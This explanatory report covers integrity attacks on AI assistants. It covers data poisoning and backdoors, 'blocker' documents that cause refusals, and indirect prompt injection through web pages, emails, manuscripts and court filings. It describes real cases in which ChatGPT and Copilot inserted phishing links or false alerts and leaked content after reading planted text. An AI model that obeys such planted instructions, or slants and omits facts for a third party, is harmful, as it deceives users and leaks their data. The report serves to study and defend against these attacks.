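# Integrity attacks that make AI models mislead their users

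## What is an integrity attack on an AI system, and who is deceived?

An integrity attack on an AI system is deliberate interference that makes the system produce output that serves the attacker instead of the system's intended purpose. The system still answers promptly and in good prose, often with links to sources, so the person using it has no obvious reason to doubt it. Such attacks matter most for assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which answer users' questions, often after reading outside sources. Each assistant runs on a language model, an AI model that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

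In an invented example, a tenant asks an assistant which carbon monoxide alarm to buy for a small flat. The assistant searches the web, reads five pages and replies that the Alder 2 is the best choice because it is cheap, its sensor lasts ten years, and reviewers prefer it to the better-known brands. The reply links to a review site, and the tenant orders the alarm. Neither the tenant nor the assistant did anything wrong, but someone working for the alarm's maker had altered one of the five pages to influence AI readers. Without the alteration, the assistant would have put a different alarm first. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) contains a similar example, in which an attacker tampers with an apartment listing so that an assistant picks it regardless of the user's stated preferences.

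### How an assistant builds an answer

Before the tenant asked about alarms, the model's developer had trained it in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model picks up general patterns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as answers that people wrote as examples and people's judgements about which answers are better.

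An operator then turns the model into a product. The operator may be a separate business or the developer itself, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that go before every conversation. When the tenant asks about alarms, the assistant fetches documents or web pages and adds them to what the model will read, a step called retrieval. The system prompt, the question and the fetched pages make up the context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers. The model's reply depends on this context and on what it learned in training. A deep-research agent is an assistant that repeats this process many times by itself, searching the web and writing a report with citations. What it fetches in one round affects what it searches for in the next.

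Much of the trouble arises because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. The operator's rules, the tenant's question and a stranger's web page all arrive as text in the model's context. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in ordinary software that lets an attacker insert database commands into a field meant for data.

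AI companies try to train models to tell the difference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the operator's (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's. Text that a tool retrieves, such as a web page, has no authority by default. This is a training target, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Even a model that met the target perfectly would remain exposed, because a page can mislead without containing any instruction. If a page gives a false figure for the life of an alarm's sensor, for example, the assistant may repeat it, because it fetched the page to use its data.

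Outsiders can get at this process in several places. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by what the attacker controls:

- Control of training data lets an attacker add or change some of the material a model learns from, which is data poisoning.
- Control of the model itself lets an attacker alter its parameters, for instance by offering other companies a doctored model to build on. The doctored model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
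- Control of a resource means that the attacker can change a document or page that the model will read while answering. This opens the way to indirect prompt injection: instructions that a third party places in such material, and that the model may follow.
- Query access is the ability to put questions to the model, which every user has.

The alarm maker's helper needed only control of a resource, which requires no access to the model or the operator's computers. Sometimes it does not even require access to the website's computers. In OpenAI's holiday-planning example, the harmful text is in a comment on a listing or in a review. Many assistants also have a memory, which keeps facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) warned in a report by its security researchers that anything an outsider gets into that memory can affect later answers.

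### NIST's definition and the three other goals

In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker who commits an integrity violation interferes with a generative AI system to force it both to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that fits the attacker's own. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that benefits nobody, such as when an assistant recommends a poor alarm because its training data were out of date. They say the damage occurs because people and businesses rely on these systems for research and everyday work, so an attacker can "weaponize the trust" these users place in them.

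The phrase "intended objectives" leaves some cases unclear. For example, an operator might quietly instruct its own shopping assistant to favour house brands. Customers could fairly complain, but it is hard to call this an attack on the system, because the system would be doing what its owner intended. The definition fits best when someone with no right to set the system's purpose interferes with it.

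NIST sets three other goals beside this one. Applied to the tenant and the alarm, the four look like this:

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker wants | In the alarm example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity violation | Output that serves the attacker instead of the system's purpose | The assistant recommends the Alder 2 because of the altered page |
| Availability breakdown | To stop others from getting timely and consistent use of the system | Text on the page sets off a long, useless task, and no answer arrives |
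| Privacy compromise | Restricted information, such as training data, the model's internals or private documents in the context | Text on the page leads the assistant to pass the tenant's address to a stranger |
| Misuse enablement | To get round technical limits that the system's owner has set on its use | The tenant talks the assistant into giving help that its owner has blocked |

The categories of integrity and availability attacks predate chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues apply both to systems that classify things and to systems that write, and their examples include altered images that make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. For generative AI, they add the category of misuse enablement.

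These are goals, and one method can serve several of them. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, so knowing that someone "injected" an assistant is not enough to identify the attacker's goal. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) survey attacks on models that handle images or sound as well as text, and treat "control and injection" as a separate family from integrity, jailbreaks, and poisoning. They put 20 of the 65 studies they tabulated under integrity and 14 under control and injection. Some of those 14 would also be integrity attacks under NIST's definition, which includes planted instructions that change a recommendation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and classify each attack by its main objective. Counts of "integrity attacks" from different authors therefore can't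 be compared without checking the definitions.

### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

The best-known attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past the limits on what the model will produce. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and Vassilev and colleagues write that in many cases the attack harms the main user. The tenant with the alarm is a main user harmed in this way.

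Jain and colleagues add that jailbreaks aim at forbidden content, while integrity attacks typically involve an innocuous request and output that stays within the developer's policies. For example, a recommendation for a carbon monoxide alarm breaks no rule, so a filter that looks for dangerous content would not flag it.

The user is usually the victim of an integrity attack but can also be the attacker. If an assistant can operate other software, a user may attack its integrity directly by manipulating the commands it sends, and so damage the operator's systems. Vassilev and colleagues list this among the aims of direct prompting. Other cases fall between the two. Microsoft found websites with "summarize" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, part of which served the website. The assistant received the request as coming from its user, who had clicked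 a button and probably never read the text.

Using AI to write disinformation is different from an integrity attack because the assistant does what its user wants. Someone who asks for twenty fake news stories and gets them has not been misled, though the stories' eventual readers may be. OpenAI's list of risks makes the same distinction. An assistant that obeys malicious text on a website has been misled by a third party, while one that helps its user do harm has followed a harmful instruction. If the user then publishes the fake stories so that other people's assistants will find and repeat them, that is also an integrity attack, because it targets those assistants and users who didn't ask for false information.

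### The parties and what attackers want

Five parties recur in these cases. The attacker wants the assistant to give a particular answer. The model developer trains the model, and the operator builds the product and writes its system prompt. The source site publishes what the assistant retrieves, and the user asks the question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three "principals" whose interests and instructions the model is meant to weigh: Anthropic itself, operators and end users. Neither the owner of a review site nor a stranger who leaves a comment there is a principal.

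With the work divided like this, each party sees only part of the chain. The operator may have a record of the conversation about alarms but not know who edited the review page. The site's owner can inspect the page but never sees the answer the model gave based on it. The tenant sees a question, an answer and perhaps some links; as OpenAI notes, users may not even know that a system prompt exists. The attacker sets out to deceive the user, but the operator and the site's owner can be unaware of the attack too. The maker of the better alarm also loses a sale, although it took no part in the conversation.

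Attackers' aims are mostly familiar from older media. They may want to sell something, defraud the user, spread propaganda, smear a rival or hide a fact. Selling is the best documented of these aims. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant degree. Three months later, Microsoft reported that in 60 days of email traffic it had found 31 companies trying to get assistants to remember them as trusted or preferred sources. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and their fields included health and finance.

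In April 2026, Google's security researchers described a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Many of the instructions were pranks. Some promoted the website owner's business over others, and some tried to keep AI systems away. Google called only attempts to steal data or destroy files "malicious", and judged the general level of skill to be low.

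Neither study shows how common the other aims are. Microsoft looked for links that tried to plant something in an assistant's memory, and Google started from well-known prompt injection phrases. Both searches would miss a government or company that publishes a plausible false article, because the article contains neither. Selling is the best-documented aim in these two studies, but this does not show that it is the most common or the most harmful.

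There is also no sharp line between attacks meant to sell something and ordinary business. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of shaping online content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it can be honest, as when a manufacturer publishes clear and accurate specifications that help assistants answer correctly. One site's author left instructions for AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. Google treated this as benign, but said the same technique could easily turn malicious if it added misinformation. Whether such text is an attack depends more on how it changes the answer than on whether it was written for a machine.

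### Forms of a manipulated answer

The tenant's answer could have gone wrong in any of these ways:

- A false statement: the assistant gives the sensor's life as ten years when it is three.
- A slanted summary: it reports the praise in the reviews at length and the complaints in half a sentence.
- A planted recommendation: it names the Alder 2 as the best buy because of the tampering.
- An omission: it leaves out a safety recall, or the one source that reported it.
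- A malicious link: it sends the tenant to a fake login page or a harmful download.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite several demonstrations in which planted instructions made a system summarise its sources wrongly, repeat information the attacker chose, or hide particular sources. They note that attackers could use the same abilities to promote fraudulent products and malicious websites.

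Some forms of attack are easier for a careful reader to catch than others. A reader can check a false statement about a sensor against the manufacturer's data sheet. Omission and slant are harder to catch because every sentence in the answer may be true. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical cases, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the answer leaves out the game's unmoderated chat and its predatory ways of charging players. In another, a user asks for the day's top news and gets a summary drawn from a single outlet.

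## How does a misleading answer differ from a refusal, a crash or an honest mistake?

Users can tell when an assistant has refused or crashed, but if someone has manipulated it to mislead them, they get an answer they usually have no reason to question. An honest mistake can read exactly like a misleading answer, although nobody caused it deliberately. These differences affect who notices a failure, how soon they notice it, and how hard it is to repair.

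### Where the distinction comes from

Computer security traditionally classifies harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read some information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. An attacker who copies a bank's customer list breaches confidentiality, one who alters a balance breaches integrity, and one who knocks the bank's website offline breaches availability. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps this scheme but uses the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

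Specialists in distributed computing, where several computers work together on one task, make a similar distinction. A computer that stops responding has a crash fault, while one that keeps responding but sends wrong or contradictory messages has a Byzantine fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name.

In the puzzle, generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another what they heard. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

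When one of three generals is a traitor, a loyal general may be unable to tell who it is. For example, the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. Lamport and colleagues showed that when senders can falsify messages like this, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, which is four for one traitor and seven for two.

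A traitor who stays silent is easier to deal with than one who lies. If messages arrive within a known time and everyone's clocks roughly agree, the receiver can wait until a deadline, conclude that nothing is coming and follow a default order. Lamport and colleagues observe that designers often assume a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly", because this saves a great deal of time and many messages. They say designers cannot assume this when a system has to be extremely reliable.

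A Byzantine fault can occur without malice, as Lamport and colleagues consider both random malfunction and "malicious intelligence" as causes. Their methods ensure that all the working computers use the same input, but if the device that supplies it is wrong, the computers will agree on a wrong result. A tenant who asks three assistants the same question has this problem if all three read the same altered page.

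*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applied the terms integrity and availability to systems that learn. Its main example was an intrusion detection system, which learns to classify network traffic as normal or hostile. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic classified as normal. An availability attack makes the system mistake each kind of traffic for the other so often that it becomes useless, and its administrators may have to switch it off.

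In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied availability attacks mainly to false alarms, in which the system blocks something legitimate. For example, a dishonest merchant might want a filter to treat a competitor's customers as intruders. Barreno and colleagues also pointed out that users who notice a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, and that the risks can be even greater if users do not notice it.

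These definitions suit a filter with only two possible outputs. An assistant can write almost anything, so its errors can't simply be counted as misses and false alarms. NIST's definition of an integrity violation works better for assistants because it is based on whose objective the output serves.

### Five outcomes for one question

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example asks how long the sensor in the Alder 2 alarm lasts. The true answer is three years. The assistant could respond in any of these ways:

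| Outcome | What the tenant sees | Who can detect it | What a log and an average accuracy score show | How recovery works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Three years", with a link | Anyone who checks the maker's data sheet | A completed request, and a right answer if a test includes the question | Nothing needs repair |
| Steered answer | "Ten years", with a link | Anyone who checks the data sheet can find the error, but finding the attack takes the page's history | A completed request, and almost no change in the average | The operator finds the altered page, stops using it and corrects earlier answers |
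| Refusal | A polite statement that the assistant cannot answer | The tenant at once, though not the reason | Usually a completed request, and a lower score only if refusals are widespread | The tenant rewords the question or looks elsewhere, and the operator looks for the cause |
| No output | An error message or an endless wait | The tenant and the operator's monitoring software | An error or a time-out, and a sharp fall in the score if the fault is general | The operator restarts the service or blocks whatever set off the fault |
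| Unprompted error | "Ten years", perhaps with a link | Anyone who checks the data sheet | The same as for a steered answer | The developer or operator corrects the model, the search or the source |

The steered answer and the unprompted error look the same in most columns, and the tenant reads "ten years" in both cases. The steered answer arose because someone working for the alarm's maker changed a page, while the unprompted error might have arisen because the model confused the Alder 2 with another alarm.

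An operator's log typically records when a request came in, whether the software completed it and how long that took, so a steered answer counts as a success. If the operator also stores the pages that the assistant retrieved, an investigator can examine them later, but somebody has to suspect the answer first.

An average accuracy score is no better at revealing a narrow attack. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the assistant normally gets 90% right. If an attack makes it get one more question wrong, the score drops from 90.00% to 89.99%. The random choice of questions already makes the score vary by about 0.3 percentage points (one standard error), thirty times as much. The test probably does not include a question about the Alder 2.

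After a crash, the operator may only need to restart the assistant so that the tenant can ask again. A restart does not fix a steered answer, because the altered page is still on the web. Even after the operator blocks the assistant from using that page, the tenant still owns the alarm and believes that its sensor will last ten years. To warn affected users, the operator needs records of which pages each answer was based on and a way to contact the people who received those answers.

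### Attacks that withhold the answer

Some attackers try to stop a model from answering. Vassilev and colleagues describe several demonstrations in which researchers used indirect prompt injection to keep an assistant from doing its job. In one, a long task delayed the answer. In another, the planted text told the model that it was not allowed to use its search tool, so it stopped using it. In others, the attack replaced letters in the output with lookalikes that other software could not process, or made the model return an empty reply.

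Anyone would notice an empty reply, but users may not notice that the assistant has lost its search tool, because it may still answer from what it learned in training, which could be years out of date.

A refusal is easier to notice than a stale answer, but users are accustomed to refusals. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested whether a single document could make a retrieval system decline a question it could otherwise answer. They built systems from six small open models and two collections, one of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and one of 8.8 million web documents. They sampled 100 questions for each collection and, for each question, added one "blocker" document that they had refined by trial and error against the same system. The model normally read the blocker alongside four ordinary documents.

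A question counted as blocked if the system answered it before the blocker document was added and failed to answer it afterwards. The blockers succeeded for between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal sought. The stated reason was a lack of information in some replies and the possibility of a harmful or misleading answer in others.

The attack was much weaker outside those conditions. When Shafran and colleagues tried the same documents on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the documents blocked between 0% and 13% of questions. Documents refined directly against three commercial models blocked 10% to 30%, but that trial used only ten questions. The attacker also had to know the user's exact wording. When the researchers reworded the questions, the success rate on the small models fell to between 2% and 16%. The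 blocking documents were also mostly odd strings of text, averaging 291 on a standard measure of how unnatural a text is, against 16 for ordinary documents. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

In the tests by Shafran and colleagues, the system never retrieved a blocker document for any question other than its target, so it still answered other questions normally, and its average score would hardly have changed. More cautious models also seemed easier to block. Of the three models the researchers could compare on a published trustworthiness ranking, the highest ranked, Llama-2-7B, was also the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the link is plausible because an attacker can exploit a model's training to decline doubtful requests.

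An attacker can also target the model's training. In an older experiment, described in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) used one method, AutoPoison, to produce both misleading answers and needless refusals. They took 52,000 examples of instructions with good answers, replaced the answers in 1% to 10% of them, and fine-tuned models on the result. Another model, GPT-3.5, wrote the replacements, which were fluent and mostly fitted the instruction.

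In one version, the replacement answers mentioned McDonald's. Models trained on them mentioned McDonald's in answers on unrelated subjects, and did so more often as the share of altered examples rose. One model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. In the other version, the replacement answers were refusals that gave reasons. When asked which US state is the largest, a model trained on these refusals replied that it had no access to real-time information. The first version is an integrity attack and the second is an availability attack, although the attacker's access and most of the procedure were the same.

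Shu and colleagues reported that the altered models did about as well as a clean one on standard tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the clean model scored 25.39% and both AutoPoison models scored 25.36%. But each question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. Because the clean model barely beat guessing, the result is weak evidence that an attack can leave a capable model's scores intact.

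The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and are long out of date. Llama 2, the newest, resisted the planted brand name better than two older models of similar size when no more than 5% of the examples were altered. Later work is less reassuring about how much data an attacker needs. By 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had planted a backdoor in models of several sizes using about 250 documents.

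### How many people are affected before the first report

The following arithmetic uses invented reporting rates to illustrate the practical harm of a plausible false answer.

Suppose a fault affects users one after another, and each reports it with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that the nth user is the first to report it is (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ × r, because the previous n − 1 users must all have stayed silent. On average, the fault affects 1/r users, up to and including the first to report it.

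Suppose each person affected by a failure has a probability r of reporting it, independently of the others. The expected number of people affected up to and including the first report is then 1/r. For an outage, r might be 0.5, since half of the people who get an error message might complain, so the expected number is 2. For a plausible false answer, r might be 0.01, because most people will not realise that anything is wrong, so the expected number is 100. The actual number varies widely. With r at 0.01, there is an even chance that the first report arrives by the 69th person, but also about a 5% chance that none of the first 300 people report anything.

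The operator may not act on the first report, because one complaint about the life of a sensor looks like any other complaint about a wrong answer. If the operator waits for five reports before investigating, the expected numbers rise to 10 and 500.

This set-up assumes that every user has the same r, that reports arrive immediately, and that nobody's report depends on anyone else's. Real outages differ from it because they often hit thousands of people at once, and an operator's monitoring software may catch them before any user writes in. An electrician might recognise a wrong figure that a tenant would accept, and a single widely read post about it could prompt many reports. If nobody affected is able to notice the problem, r is zero and no report ever comes. A later section covers experiments on how often people notice manipulated answers.

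### Cases that fall between the categories

Suppose a restaurant owner plants a document that stops an assistant from answering questions about the restaurant's hygiene, while the assistant still answers every other question about restaurants in the town. Under the 2010 taxonomy, this would be a targeted availability attack. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an attacker who mis-trains a spam filter to block one particular legitimate message. Yet the owner may gain as much from the missing answer as from a false report that the kitchen is spotless. Shafran and colleagues list similar motives for blocking answers, such as suppressing bad reviews, a criminal record or customers' complaints.

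The wording of the refusal can help show whether the attack is an integrity attack as well as an availability attack. If the assistant replies that its sources contain nothing about hygiene when they include a failed inspection, the customer is left with a false belief that suits the owner, so it is both. If the assistant replies only that it cannot discuss the subject, the customer gets no answer but has not been misled about the kitchen, so it is only an availability attack.

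Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is stealthier than a wrong answer, because nobody can fact-check it and language models often refuse anyway. They did not test this on users. The argument is convincing about hiding the attack, since a customer who gets a refusal has little reason to suspect the restaurant's owner. It is less convincing about hiding the lack of an answer, because the customer knows the question is still open and can look up the inspection elsewhere. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to keep looking.

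Leaving out a source is different again, because the user gets an answer, but it doesn't mention the failed inspection. Vassilev and colleagues list the suppression of sources under integrity, which makes sense because the service as a whole is available and its output favours the attacker. But they list disabling a search tool under availability, although this can also leave the user with a fluent answer that omits the failed inspection. The two categories differ in the attacker's aim, which the user cannot tell from the answer.

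The survey by Jain and colleagues and the NIST taxonomy both leave out errors that no attacker caused, but such errors can still look suspicious. While testing their defences, Shafran and colleagues asked a system in Hindi why people celebrate Holi. The system had no planted documents, but it mistranslated the question and replied about Passover. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place because the question had triggered a filter for sexual content. If someone with a grudge against the series had been under suspicion, that refusal might have looked like evidence against them.

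### Why the answer alone rarely proves an attack

To attribute a misleading answer to an integrity attack, an investigator has to show that someone interfered deliberately and that the interference changed the answer, but the text of the answer usually doesn't show either.

Ordinary failures are common enough to hide deliberate ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 5,000 are wrong for ordinary reasons and 100 are wrong because of an attack. A wrong answer picked at random then has about a 2% chance (100 in 5,100) of being the result of an attack. Ordinary refusals can hide deliberate ones too. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, rewording a question made the system stop answering it between 5% and 14% of the time, depending on the model, even with no blocker present.

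Comparing texts automatically does not reliably identify refusals. One successful blocker led a model to write a long apology for not knowing how many seasons of the series *Goliath* there are. On a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning, the apology scored 0.78 against the system's genuine answer and 0.34 against the refusal the researchers were aiming for. It mentioned the same series and subject as the genuine answer, and differed mainly in not answering the question. To count refusals, Shafran and colleagues had to ask another model, GPT-4, whether each reply answered the question.

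They ran each system once without the planted document and once with it, so they could be sure their blockers were responsible. An operator with a stored copy of the retrieved pages can run a similar test by removing the suspect page and asking the question again. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the operator may have to repeat the test many times. The tenant has only the answer and a link, and cannot run this test.

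Even a clear result from such a test identifies only the page that changed the answer. The figure of ten years could be a reviewer's typo or could have been true of an earlier version of the alarm. If a brand name was planted, the model's owner might be responsible, since Shu and colleagues note that owners could use the same training technique to advertise in their own models' answers. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs evidence outside the answer, such as the page's editing history, payments, or the same change on several unrelated sites.

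## How can hidden content in a web page, email or image change an assistant's answer?

In an indirect prompt injection, a web page or email contains a stranger's instructions, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's question. The user often can't notice them, because pages and emails can contain text that reaches the model but never appears on the screen.

### Why the model can't simply ignore planted instructions

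When the tenant asks about carbon monoxide alarms, the assistant's software usually adds markers to the context showing where the system prompt, the question and each retrieved page begin. The model then writes its reply a piece at a time, and anything in the context can influence each piece. The markers help only because the developer trained the model to treat the text after them differently, and that training sometimes fails. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, write that many applications cannot reliably separate instructions from outside data.

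NIST's comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of these attacks better than it explains how to prevent them. A database follows a strict grammar, so a programmer can send it a command and a customer's data separately, and the database will not run the data as a command. The language models behind today's assistants have no separate input for data.

A rule to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would not work either, because users often want an assistant to act on what it reads. The tenant might ask it to list the steps in the alarm's installation manual, or to answer whatever the landlord asks in an email. Both texts contain instructions, and the model has to work out which ones the user wants it to act on. A planted instruction takes effect when the model gets this wrong.

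Greshake and colleagues described and named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, and small applications they had built. They planted instructions in web pages they had prepared and got Bing Chat to summarise material wrongly, withhold a chosen newspaper as a source, and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. These were single demonstrations without success rates, on a product that Microsoft has since replaced with Copilot. They showed that the attack was possible, and researchers have since looked for it in newer products.

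### A false security alert inside ChatGPT

In spring 2026 the security company Permiso tested what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that an attacker has altered. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how the researchers added a short passage to the introductory page of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in the Firefox browser and chose the option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the project normally, then added a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link that the researchers controlled.

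In a second version, the reply contained a QR code. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the office computer's security checks don't apply. In a third, the reply loaded an image from an outside server, which revealed to the server's owner the user's internet address and when ChatGPT produced the answer. This leak is a privacy breach, but the false notice is an integrity attack in NIST's sense. The researchers got the same behaviour from a page on their own website, so GitHub was not the cause. They say Firefox wasn't either.

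In these tests, the model followed instructions from the page, and ChatGPT's interface then displayed the resulting link as a clickable part of the reply, with no label showing its source. Permiso considers the display failure more serious because the link gains the assistant's credibility. That failure is probably also easier to fix, since an interface can label or disable outside links even if the model keeps making mistakes.

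The evidence consists of worked examples with screenshots. Permiso doesn't say how many attempts it made, so its tests show that ChatGPT could produce such a reply in May 2026 but not how often it would.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April, and OpenAI answered the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. OpenAI first classed this as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had already told the company about the problem. Permiso published its findings on 29 May without mentioning a fix. A few days later, Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) noted that the outlet had asked OpenAI for comment, but included no reply.

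### Email summaries in Microsoft Copilot

Permiso had found a similar problem in Microsoft Copilot a few months earlier, with emails instead of web pages. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where an office worker can ask for a summary: a button in Outlook, a chat panel beside the email, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meeting program.

Copilot responded differently to the same kind of email depending on where it was used. The Outlook button refused to summarise an email with an obvious planted instruction, but became less predictable when the researchers made the email longer and more natural. The chat panel was usually more cautious, but sometimes followed the instruction. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write an ordinary summary and then add the attacker's text. An employee who had seen Copilot refuse to summarise a suspicious email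 in Outlook might reasonably but wrongly expect the same protection in Teams.

In some tests Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link, so anyone who clicked it would have sent that content to the attacker. One planted passage could therefore serve two of the attacker goals NIST describes, deceiving the user with the false alert and leaking the company's information.

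Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of the report on 23 January 2026. It traced part of the problem to how some email programs displayed content and handled links, and finished releasing a fix on 11 March. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), an entry on the flaw, lists it as officially fixed and not exploited. The entry rates the possible harm to confidentiality as high and to integrity as low. This scoring system defines integrity in terms of improper changes to data, so a false alert that a worker believes hardly counts as harm to integrity.

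The fix closed the flaw that Permiso reported, but Copilot may still follow other planted instructions. Gavish (2026) wrote in April, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, about Google's competing office assistant, and said that no one-time fix solves this kind of problem.

### A controlled test of an email summariser

Permiso's demonstrations had no comparison group. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a more controlled test by the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an email summariser on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and wrote two versions of a business email about an invoice, which looked almost identical to a person reading them in Outlook. One version contained hidden text with a false sum, a false date and instructions to the summariser. This text made up nearly half of what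 the model received.

Gibney fixed the criteria in advance and ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and the false sum of €46,200, more than five times the real amount. None of the summaries of the clean email gave either. The altered email's summaries also left out the real deadline and a person's name, both of which appeared in every clean summary. No summary mentioned that the email contained contradictory information, so a reader would have had to open the email to find the error.

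The result is weaker than ten out of ten suggests. Gibney set the model to vary its wording as little as possible, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single trial. The test used only one email and one model. The summariser also had no protection. Its software merged the email's headers and body into a single text, and its system prompt was two sentences long. Gibney acknowledges these limits and calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test shows only what the model does without protection, so it doesn't estimate how Outlook, Copilot or any other commercial product would behave, and it revealed no flaw for a vendor to fix.

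### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In the tests so far, researchers deceived their own assistants, but scientists have also used the method on other people. Some researchers who review papers submitted to journals and conferences hand the work to a language model, even where the rules forbid it. In June 2025, readers found that several papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, contained hidden instructions to any AI system that might review them. The attacker in these cases is the paper's author, and the people misled are the reviewer who relies on the model and the editors who rely on the review.

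*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, including which strengths to praise.

It is harder to say whether the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a simple trial of some of the instructions found in these papers. The model did not follow the instruction to leave out weaknesses. It wrote a positive review when told to, but it also gave the paper a very high rating without the hidden text, so the trial doesn't show that the instruction made a difference.

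*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested hidden instructions on a larger scale, with about a thousand AI-written reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so an attack could raise those models' rates by less than five percentage points.

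To get around this ceiling, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests systems for AI-assisted reviewing, added manipulative text to ICLR papers that human reviewers had rejected. Even without the added text, these papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. *Beyond Imitation* suggests that their authors had improved them after rejection and before posting them publicly. That may be part of the explanation, but the models' general leniency would also produce high scores. A hidden instruction matters most when an honest AI review would have been negative, and lenient models produce few such cases to measure.

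The conferences condemned the practice without waiting for these measurements. In 2025 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) stated that hiding an instruction to get a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. Their rules forbade reviewers to write reviews with language models, so in principle the attack should not have affected any review. The organisers said this was no excuse, and compared hiding the instruction to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. They allowed hidden text that only tests whether a reviewer has used a language model. Such text also changes the model's output, but does not change the verdict on the paper.

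### Hidden instructions in court filings

The same method appeared in a Connecticut court case in 2026. A man suing the New York Bariatric Group, a medical company, without a lawyer had asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond. The chief clerk refused. According to the court's description, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, a motion of 24 July contained hidden instructions for any AI model reading it to agree with the plaintiff and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

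The attempt could not have worked. 404 Media reported that someone working at the court found the text and that, according to the judge, Walter Spader Jr., no AI system handles the court's documents. The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

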